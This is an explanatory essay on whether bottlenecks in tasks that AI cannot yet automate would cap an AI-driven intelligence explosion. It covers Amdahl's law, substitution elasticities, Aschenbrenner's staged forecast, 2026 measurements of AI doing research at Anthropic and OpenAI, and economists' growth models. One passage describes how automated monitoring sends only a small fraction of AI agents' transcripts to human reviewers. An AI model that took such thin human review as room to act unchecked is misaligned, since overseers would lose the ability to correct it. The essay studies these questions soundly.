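# The complementarity and long-tail bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion

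## What the objection says and the arithmetic behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress that would begin once AI systems do AI research. One objection, from computer engineering and growth economics, is that AI cannot speed up research much while some necessary part of the work still needs people, because the slowest necessary part sets the pace of the whole. Supporters of this objection use "complementarity" to mean that plenty of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another, and "long tail" to mean the share of a researcher's tasks that takes longest to automate.

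In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Later versions of the argument assume less at the start. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of the essay series Situational Awareness, quotes Good but requires only machines about as capable as human researchers, running in hundreds of millions of copies. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that the leading developers already use AI in their own research, often with new models that they have not yet released. It found no consensus among experts on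 whether progress will accelerate or level off.

Writers use "intelligence explosion" in two senses. Some mean self-sustaining acceleration. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill state the condition for this using r, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Once AI does the research, better AI is itself more research input, so if r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. They add that this cannot continue forever because physical limits eventually push r below 1.

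Others mean a large but bounded surge, in which research jumps to a much faster pace, whether or not it accelerates further. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, a speed-up of at least ten times. That would count as an explosion in this sense even if progress then slowed. The distinction matters because the objection puts a cap on the speed-up. Any cap rules out self-sustaining acceleration while it holds, but only a low cap rules out a surge.

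### Amdahl's law

The best-known form of the cap is a rule from computer design. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that data-management "housekeeping" had made up about 40% of executed instructions for ten years and seemed to run only in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve this overhead but would probably not cut it to a third. If it is halved, the remaining overhead equals a fifth of the original work. Extra processors cannot speed up that fifth, so the whole job can run at most five times faster. Cutting the overhead to a third would raise the limit to seven and a half times. Amdahl's own estimate was five to seven times.

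The 1967 paper has no equations, but the formula takes only a few steps. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share p of that time goes to work that some new tool can accelerate. If the tool makes this work s times faster, it now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1−p. The new total is (1−p) + p/s, and the job as a whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−p) + p/s).

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1−p), which it never exceeds.

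Now take an AI researcher with a 40-hour week. If AI does 70% of the work instantly, 12 hours remain, and the researcher gets through at most 3.3 weeks' work in a week. At 90%, four hours remain and the limit is 10. At 99% only 24 minutes remain and the limit is 100. With AI that is fast but not instantaneous, the gains are smaller:

| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
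|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI can do 70% of the work, making it infinitely fast at that work instead of ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 2.7 to 3.3. Once AI is fast at the tasks it can do, automating a few more tasks helps much more than making it faster. The first 90 percentage points of automation raise the maximum speedup from 1 to 10, and the next nine raise it to 100. By this arithmetic, AI must take over at least 90% of the work to produce a decade of progress in a year, which is why so much of the argument concerns the long tail of remaining tasks.

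### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

Economists reached a similar idea by studying whole economies. William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services grow. As the fast-improving industries' products get cheaper, people don't buy enough more of them to make up for the fall in price, so spending shifts towards whatever has stayed expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, to AI. It argues that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The same shift could happen inside a laboratory. If AI made programming nearly free, nearly all the money and time spent on research would go to the things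 AI could not do.

A weak link is a necessary task that limits the output of the whole. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory takes its name from the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. As Timothy Taylor recounts on the blog Conversable Economist, the seals turned brittle in record cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded regardless of how well its other parts worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s and inverts matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

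The standard way to put a number on this is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For a process that combines machine work X and human work L, with weights a and 1−a, output is

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If machine work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of machine to human work by about σ%. When σ is below 1, this ratio rises by less than the relative price falls, so the share of spending on machines falls. Economists call such inputs complements, and the falling share is Baumol's pattern.

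The ceiling follows from the sign of ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of X and goes to zero as machine work grows without limit. Output then approaches Y = (1−a)^(1/ρ)·L, a fixed multiple of human work. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and the machine term and output both grow without limit. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes X^a·L^(1−a), which also has no upper limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show the simplest weak-link case, with many tasks and no weights. If every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of the remaining task. If the other outputs are large but finite, the total is lower still.

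Amdahl's law is one member of this family. Set ρ to −1, which means σ = 0.5, let the weight a be the share p, and let the inputs be the speeds of the two parts, s and 1. The CES function then turns into 1/(p/s + (1−p)), which is Amdahl's formula. This kind of average is the weighted harmonic mean, as Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out. Two equally weighted inputs that both start at 1 have a harmonic mean of 1, and if one of them becomes infinite the mean rises only to 2. Other values of σ put the ceiling for the same two inputs somewhere else:

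| σ | ρ | Highest possible output when one input is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no ceiling |

The objection therefore needs σ to be well below 1, because at 0.9 the ceiling exists but is too high to matter much. The O-ring story is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a process fails whenever one part fails, that part is necessary, but a part can be necessary even when σ = 1, where there is no ceiling.

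### The argument in premises

The objection can now go into four steps:

1. The tasks that make up AI research are complements.
2. Some of those tasks will resist automation for a long time.
3. Reorganising the work cannot get round them.
4. Therefore AI progress speeds up only by a bounded factor until AI can do those tasks too.

The case for complementarity rests mostly on history. Benjamin Jones remarks that a computer takes a minute to invert a large regression matrix that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Jones's paper also cites estimates across hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put ρ at about −1 for the median field. Those estimates come from differences among the people on research teams, so applying them to machines requires a further assumption. Aghion and colleagues argue on more theoretical grounds that if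 σ in research were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and the ordinary accumulation of equipment would be enough to produce explosive growth without AI. The absence of such growth so far therefore counts against easy substitution. None of this settles the value of σ for AI research, and the table above shows how much depends on it.

Whether some tasks will resist automation for long is a forecast, and Amdahl's paper gives a reason for caution in making it. He wrote that it is hard at any given time to foresee how engineers will overcome a bottleneck, but that they had overcome each one so far. Aschenbrenner accepts that there is a long tail but replies that it would add only a couple of years. In an online discussion of the forecast *AI 2027*, under the heading *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one side argued that a chain cannot be as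 strong as its strongest link. A possible answer, raised in the same discussion, is to read each milestone in the forecast as a statement about the weakest link. A "superhuman coder" would then have to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including whichever one holds up the rest. This reading is consistent with the arithmetic, but the whole dispute then becomes about when AI will reach the milestone.

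The objection assumes that researchers will not reorganise their work. People leave this premise unstated more often than any other, and it is probably the easiest to challenge. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel observed that larger problems can shrink the sequential share to almost nothing, which makes very large numbers of processors efficient. Researchers might likewise change their work to rely more on the steps that AI speeds up. A participant in the *AI 2027* discussion acknowledged that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could partly make up for experiments that are no faster to code and execute.

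Benjamin Jones gives a numerical example in which machines become infinitely productive at tasks that take up a third of a research budget. If every project keeps the same mix of tasks, the laboratory moves the freed third to the remaining tasks and completes 1.5 times as many projects, as Amdahl's law predicts. In Jones's model, with ρ at −1, the laboratory can also change the mix and put more of the now-free machine work into each project, which adds another factor of 1.5, for 2.25 in all. By the same reasoning, the ceiling at 90% automation rises from 10 to 100. A ceiling remains in both cases, so the premise holds in its strict form, but the ceiling can be much higher than Amdahl's law suggests. How much higher depends on whether extra machine work improves a project that gets no more human attention than before.

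### Limits that outlast automation

Two other limits often appear alongside this objection, and Aghion and colleagues keep all three apart. A simple way to distinguish them is to ask which limits would remain if AI could do every task a human researcher does. The long-tail limit would disappear by definition.

The leading example of a scarce input is computing power. AI research needs experiments that use a great deal of it, so a million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have to wait for results. Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by better algorithms alone. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the CES function to thinking and research compute to examine whether the two are complements. Physical limits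 could also be bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues contrast computation, which has become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by Carnot's theorem.

The capacity to use many researchers at once can also be scarce. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Phil Trammell, Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments also have steps that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need a way to avoid repeating one another's work.

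Diminishing returns are a separate problem, because they would slow research even if every input were plentiful. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more effort. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort brings only about a third of a doubling in US productivity over the long run. AI might relieve part of this problem. Aghion and colleagues note that people take longer and longer to learn what their predecessors knew, which may be less of a burden for a machine that can absorb far more of it. But if the good ideas themselves are running out, better AI would not change what is left to discover.

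The parameter r measures these returns, which determine whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Davidson and colleagues put r for software at around 1 or slightly higher, and they give roughly even odds that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. Their estimate starts once AI has taken over all the research, so it doesn't cover how long the last human tasks would delay progress before then.

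## Aschenbrenner's reply that the long tail only delays the explosion

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner grants most of the objection. He gives the usual example from economic history. Machines took over about 80% of the work people did in 1800, but growth did not explode, because people moved to the remaining 20%, which became the bottleneck. He thinks the economists' model of this is correct. He also accepts that AI short of full automation, such as a very good coding assistant, would speed up algorithmic progress only a little, and that the last 10% of an AI researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate.

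He then argues that an intelligence explosion requires automating only AI research, which is a small part of the economy. It could therefore begin while people still do jobs such as cutting hair and most industries have barely adopted AI. AI research is also fully virtual. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, codes an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, whereas a biologist may need a laboratory and human subjects. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were simple, such as the residual connection, which just adds a layer's input to its output.

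This narrowing removes many hard tasks from the long tail, but the remaining tasks still depend on one another. A laboratory whose AI can write code but cannot choose experiments is held back by the task it cannot automate, just as an economy is when its machines can farm but cannot cut hair. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also requires AI to automate the remaining research tasks soon. He expects this to take no more than a few years, through another generation of models or some "unhobbling", his word for removing an obvious limitation that stops a model from finishing the job.

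He also expects AI's abilities to be uneven. AI might code better than the best engineers while still having blind spots elsewhere, and by the time it reaches human level at its worst skill, it will be far beyond human level at others. A long tail could therefore make the eventual jump sharper. Suppose AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest. If AI learns the last 10% early, when it is four times faster than people at everything, the overall speed-up rises from 3.1 to 4. If it learns the last 10% late, when it is 100 times faster at the older tasks and ten times faster at the new ones, the speed-up rises from 9.2 to 53.

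### The staged forecast

Aschenbrenner sets out a possible timetable with the tail included. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to it.

| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up | What Amdahl's law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most engineering, with blind spots in other areas | 1.5–2 | AI instantly does a third to a half of the work |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of research | 3 or more | At 90%, AI works about 4 times faster than people |
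| 2028/29 | All of it | 10 or more | AI does more than 90%; at 99%, it works 11 times faster |

The middle stage's speedup is modest by this test, well below the ceiling of 10 at 90% automation. Aschenbrenner allows for human bottlenecks and for trouble coordinating a huge organisation of AI researchers. The last stage's speedup of 10 can't be reached while people still do a tenth of the work, however fast the AIs are. His numbers are consistent with Amdahl's law, but the law neither supports nor contradicts his dates.

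Aschenbrenner gives one reason why the tail might shorten, which is that speeding up research threefold will also speed up the search for the missing abilities. Three years of work at the old pace would then take one year, but thirty years of work would still take ten.

### Years or decades

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for a short tail is how fast AI has improved so far. Someone who expects a longer tail can answer that the last tasks to be automated are the ones that existing training methods handle worst, so progress on other tasks is a poor guide to them. For example, a model learning to code gets plenty of feedback because code either passes its tests or fails. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and even a large laboratory makes few such choices, so a model would have much less feedback to learn from.

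Aschenbrenner has a partial answer to this. An intern at a leading laboratory told him that they had suggested many experiments to a senior researcher, who could already predict the results. If this kind of judgement comes from having seen many experiments, developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of millions of them. It seems plausible that this would teach the model to predict whether an experiment will work, but less clear that it would teach the model which questions are worth asking.

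The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that this second ability may matter less than people think. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem, without that ability. He thinks AI research depends on it even less, since laboratories mainly want recipes that make training more efficient or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented it two years earlier.

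The example is useful, but it benefits from hindsight, because finding the right combination of old ideas looks like a well-defined search problem once someone has done it. Patel's argument is strongest where a laboratory already has a measurable target, such as the cost of training a model to a given level. Someone still has to choose the target and notice when it stops being a good one.

Supervision is a part of the long tail that people might choose to keep doing themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) noted that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But such decisions need not take up a fixed share of the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts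 of AI agents' work each week, and about 50 of them go to human reviewers. A company can keep people in charge without slowing down much if they review only a small part of the work, though this may not be safe.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, was the most detailed early attempt to estimate the length of the tail. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that training the more capable system would take about four orders of magnitude more "effective compute", meaning hardware multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. His model takes that gap as an assumption and calculates how fast spending, better chips and better algorithms would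 cover it, while AI increasingly speeds up the research itself. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

That agrees with Aschenbrenner's "few years", but I would not count it as much independent support, because the size of the gap was a guess.

 A wider gap would have produced a longer tail.

### How much of the research AI did in 2026

There is now data on the first of Aschenbrenner's stages. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research its model Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a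 scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work typically involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. These figures are limited as a test of the long tail because Claude rated its own contribution, and because they measure shares of tasks, which may differ from the shares of researchers' time used in Amdahl's law.

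OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents also ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments.

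By November, OpenAI's agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Aschenbrenner was right that abilities would be uneven, but he expected coding to be among the first skills to become superhuman, and complex inference coding is one of the agents' weak spots.

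### How much faster research went

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

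The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. It also mostly concerns well-defined tasks, where AI is strongest. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply have increased its training compute by an unusual amount. That explanation now looks weaker, because Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

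A doubling may look small compared with agents running three times as many hours as people, or AI playing a part in nearly all the work. One reason is that those figures measure activity, which includes agents' failed attempts and things researchers would not have bothered to try before labour was cheap. Another is that the slower human steps still hold up the rest.

The other part is that labour is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

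1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require both research labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then increase by a factor of four to nine.
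3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the factor today must be higher still, perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12, close to Cotra's figure, but this is weak confirmation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

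How much we can learn about the long tail from the record depends on whether Cotra's conversion is right. If research labour is only twice as productive, AI might be leaving half the job untouched, and the tail could be very large. If it is ten times as productive, Amdahl's law implies that the part of the job AI does not speed up is no more than a tenth. Even if Claude instantly completed the 26% of tasks that it leads, the speed-up would be only 1.35 times, so most of the tenfold gain would have to come from tasks that people still lead.

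The same conversion makes Aschenbrenner's later stages harder to reach. With 90% of the work automated, research labour can become at most ten times as productive, so algorithmic progress can become at most 3.2 times as fast, just above his figure of 3. For progress to become ten times as fast, research labour would have to become a hundred times as productive, so AI would have to do more than 99% of the work unless researchers reorganised it around what AI does well.

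### How forecasters responded

Aschenbrenner's first stage has held up well. He forecast that AI would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, and METR's estimate for overall progress is in that range. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But this stage was never the main point of dispute, because someone who believes the long tail is hard to automate can accept all of it and still expect progress to stall at 90%.

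Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index suggests that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. But the curve so far covers the easier tasks, and the long-tail objection is that it will flatten near the top. More direct evidence comes from METR, which saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public cannot tell how closely METR looked at the last tasks left to humans.

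Patel changed his mind in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because of progress in mathematics, so his forecast depends on how closely AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at.

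Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that Aschenbrenner's timetable combines. METR's findings made him much more inclined to think that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderately more inclined to think that progress will then keep accelerating, partly because computing power could become a bottleneck. Without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, well short of Aschenbrenner's ten times.

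Before this evidence appeared, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had argued that the wait would be much longer. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required complementary changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Aschenbrenner can reply that a laboratory does not need to transform farming or law to automate its own research, but this reply is weaker if the missing complements are inside the laboratory.

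## How economists model partly automated research

How much a missing complement slows a laboratory depends on what else the laboratory can change. Several economists have modelled research in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. Two of the main models treat tasks as complements throughout, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. A third starts without bottlenecks and then adds them. The models' results range from a slow rise in growth over decades to an explosion within a few years.

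### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Benjamin Jones models how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. The speed depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are, which he measures with θ (the same as ρ here). The laboratory buys human and machine work at given prices, uses a machine wherever it is cheaper, and spreads its budget over the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

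Suppose machines take a share s of the budget at first. AI then takes over more tasks, leaving people with a fraction h of the tasks they used to do. If machines become infinitely good at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 / (h·(1−s)))^(1/(1−σ)).

Jones sets s at one third, because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in official statistics. He sets ρ at −1, so σ is 0.5 and the exponent is 2. The ceiling is then 4 if AI takes over 25% of human tasks, and 225 if it takes over 90%.

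Amdahl's law caps the speedup from 90% automation at only 10 times. Treating each task as causing a delay equal to 1 divided by the work that goes into it shows where the difference comes from. With ρ at −1, the speed of research is 1 divided by the sum of these delays. At first, people's tasks cause two thirds of the total delay. Once infinitely good machines do everything except a tenth of those tasks, only a fifteenth of the original delay is left, so research would go 15 times faster even if everyone still working stayed at the same task.

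But the laboratory can also move its whole budget to the remaining tasks, which used to get a fifteenth of it. Each then gets 15 times as much human work and causes a fifteenth of the delay. The two gains multiply to a factor of 225. Amdahl's law includes only one of them, because it keeps every project's mix of human and machine work fixed.

The next table applies the same calculation to other values of σ.

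| σ | 25% of human tasks automated, people stay put | 25%, people move | 90%, people stay put | 90%, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 225 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 8 | 225 | 3,375 |

Moving people matters most when σ is low, because plentiful machine work then does little to make up for scarce human work. Moving them also changes how much automation a large speedup requires. By Amdahl's law, AI must do 90% of the work before research can go ten times faster. In Jones's model, with σ at 0.5, AI needs to take over only a little more than half of the human tasks, but it would have to be infinitely good at them. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about ten times.

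These figures rest on Jones's simplifying assumption that people are equally good at every task. This may be roughly true when AI takes over coding and engineers switch to checking results or designing experiments. It is less plausible if the last task left to people is choosing a research direction. A laboratory may have only a few people who do this well, and ten times as many people working on it may not make the choice ten times better. Jones also holds wages fixed, but if every laboratory wanted the same few people, their pay would rise and each budget would buy less of their time. When the remaining task needs such scarce skill, the columns in which people do not switch tasks are the better guide.

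New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites a comment by the economist Bronwyn Hall that computers made some key tasks in particle physics vastly faster, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones's ceilings describe only the initial jump in speed, which diminishing returns would then reduce.

### Estimates of σ

Jones's value of ρ ≈ −1 comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on research teams. They found a negative ρ in every field, which is good evidence that strong colleagues do not fully make up for weak ones. But a team of people and AI agents may divide its work quite differently from a team made up only of people.

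He also uses history to test whether progress in a whole field explodes when researchers become vastly better at one important task. AlphaFold made predicting a protein's structure far easier, but designing a drug takes many other steps, and drug discovery as a whole did not speed up nearly as much. Such cases are evidence against a σ of 1 or more, but it is hard to tell from them whether σ is 0.5 or 0.67. The difference matters because, at 90% automation, the ceiling in the table is 15 times higher at 0.67 than at 0.5.

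Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an even lower value, σ = 0.3, or ρ of about −2.3. They take it from research on how easily firms replace workers with equipment. One review of that research puts the average elasticity at 0.3, while two more recent studies find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper bounds on σ between tasks, because a firm can also respond to higher wages by giving machines new tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace.

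They also cite information technology, whose share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers have become vastly more powerful. Falling prices outweighed the growth in quantity, as expected when σ is below 1.

None of these estimates comes from AI research. Benjamin Jones suggests getting one by taking a benchmark made up of many research tasks, varying the quality of the work on some of them, and measuring the effect on the final result. PaperBench, for instance, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade separately. Jones warns against relying on the average score, because an AI that gets most steps right may still fail to produce a working result.

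### Growth while the last tasks hold out

Jones and Tonetti start with a simple case. Suppose some group of tasks accounts for a share s of spending, and machines become infinitely productive at all of them while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, infinite productivity at everything the software industry does would raise GDP by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, it would raise GDP by less than 1%, and even if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth.

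These numbers are much smaller than Benjamin Jones's, but the formulas are closely related. His exponent, 1/(1−σ), is larger by 1 because it includes the effect of moving people and money to the remaining tasks. If the economy could move them freely, the gain from automating a third of it would rise from about 19% to 78% at σ = 0.3.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation spreads over time as better ideas make machines more productive. Machines then take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that if this share had stayed at its 1950 level, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor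 productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and equipment used to produce it.

That result supports the idea that spreading machines to new tasks matters more than improving them at old ones. But Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at the tasks each performed. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, this lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

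What happens in the long run depends on the last tasks:

- **Machines never take over some of them.** Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If 5% of tasks remain and machines are infinitely good at the rest, output ends up about 3.6 times higher at σ = 0.3.
- **Machines take over all of them by some date.** Growth explodes.
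- **The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.** Growth may explode or settle at a constant rate, depending on how fast machines take over tasks.

If automation continues at its historical pace, these three futures look almost identical for 75 years. Growth reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Charles Jones raised the 2040 growth figure for the faster case to 13%.

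For the third future, Jones and Tonetti give a rough test of whether growth explodes. They divide the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year by 1−σ, then add the 0.5% improvement in human work. Growth explodes if the total is above the economy's initial growth rate of 3%. At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. The historical rate is 1.7%, just below that threshold, and the rate in the computer industry is about 4%. At σ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.25%, so by the same test even the historical rate would eventually lead to an explosion.

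### Applying an economy-wide model to AI research

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in this model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so a better training algorithm counts the same as a better tractor, and AI has no separate way to improve itself. New ideas also help all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. Coey suggests adding to the model a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI.

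The blogger Bayesian Investor objects to the forecast more than to the equations. He expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour by around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, so the argument should be about how fast automation spreads.

Jones and Tonetti can reasonably reply to the point about digital workers that their model already lets machines fully replace people at any task where machines are cheaper. A digital worker is a new kind of machine, and it removes a bottleneck only if it can do a task that earlier machines could not. Directing research at the bottlenecks would shorten the long tail of unautomated tasks, but it would not raise the limit those tasks impose while they remain. They can also point out that their faster case ends in an explosion.

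The lack of a separate loop for AI research is a harder objection to answer. A laboratory could automate its own work long before the rest of the economy is automated, and a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent this. Measurement is part of the difficulty. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2025) that draw on Jones and Tonetti's work note that the production of ideas is harder to study than the production of goods, because it requires a measure of the output of ideas. The GDP forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the pace inside an AI laboratory. The model is more useful for showing that the outcome depends on both σ and how fast the tail shrinks.

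### The race between AI labour and the tail

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors, such as software and hardware, and let progress in one sector raise the productivity of research in the others. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

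The condition is simplest for software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and no bottlenecks (σ = 1). Suppose AI does a share f of the research tasks. When software gets 1% better, the laboratory has 1% more effective AI labour, so total research effort rises by f%. That extra effort raises the level of software by f·r%, where r measures the returns to research. If f·r is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. With r at 1.2, AI would need to do more than 83% of the tasks, so an explosion could begin while people still did a tenth of them.

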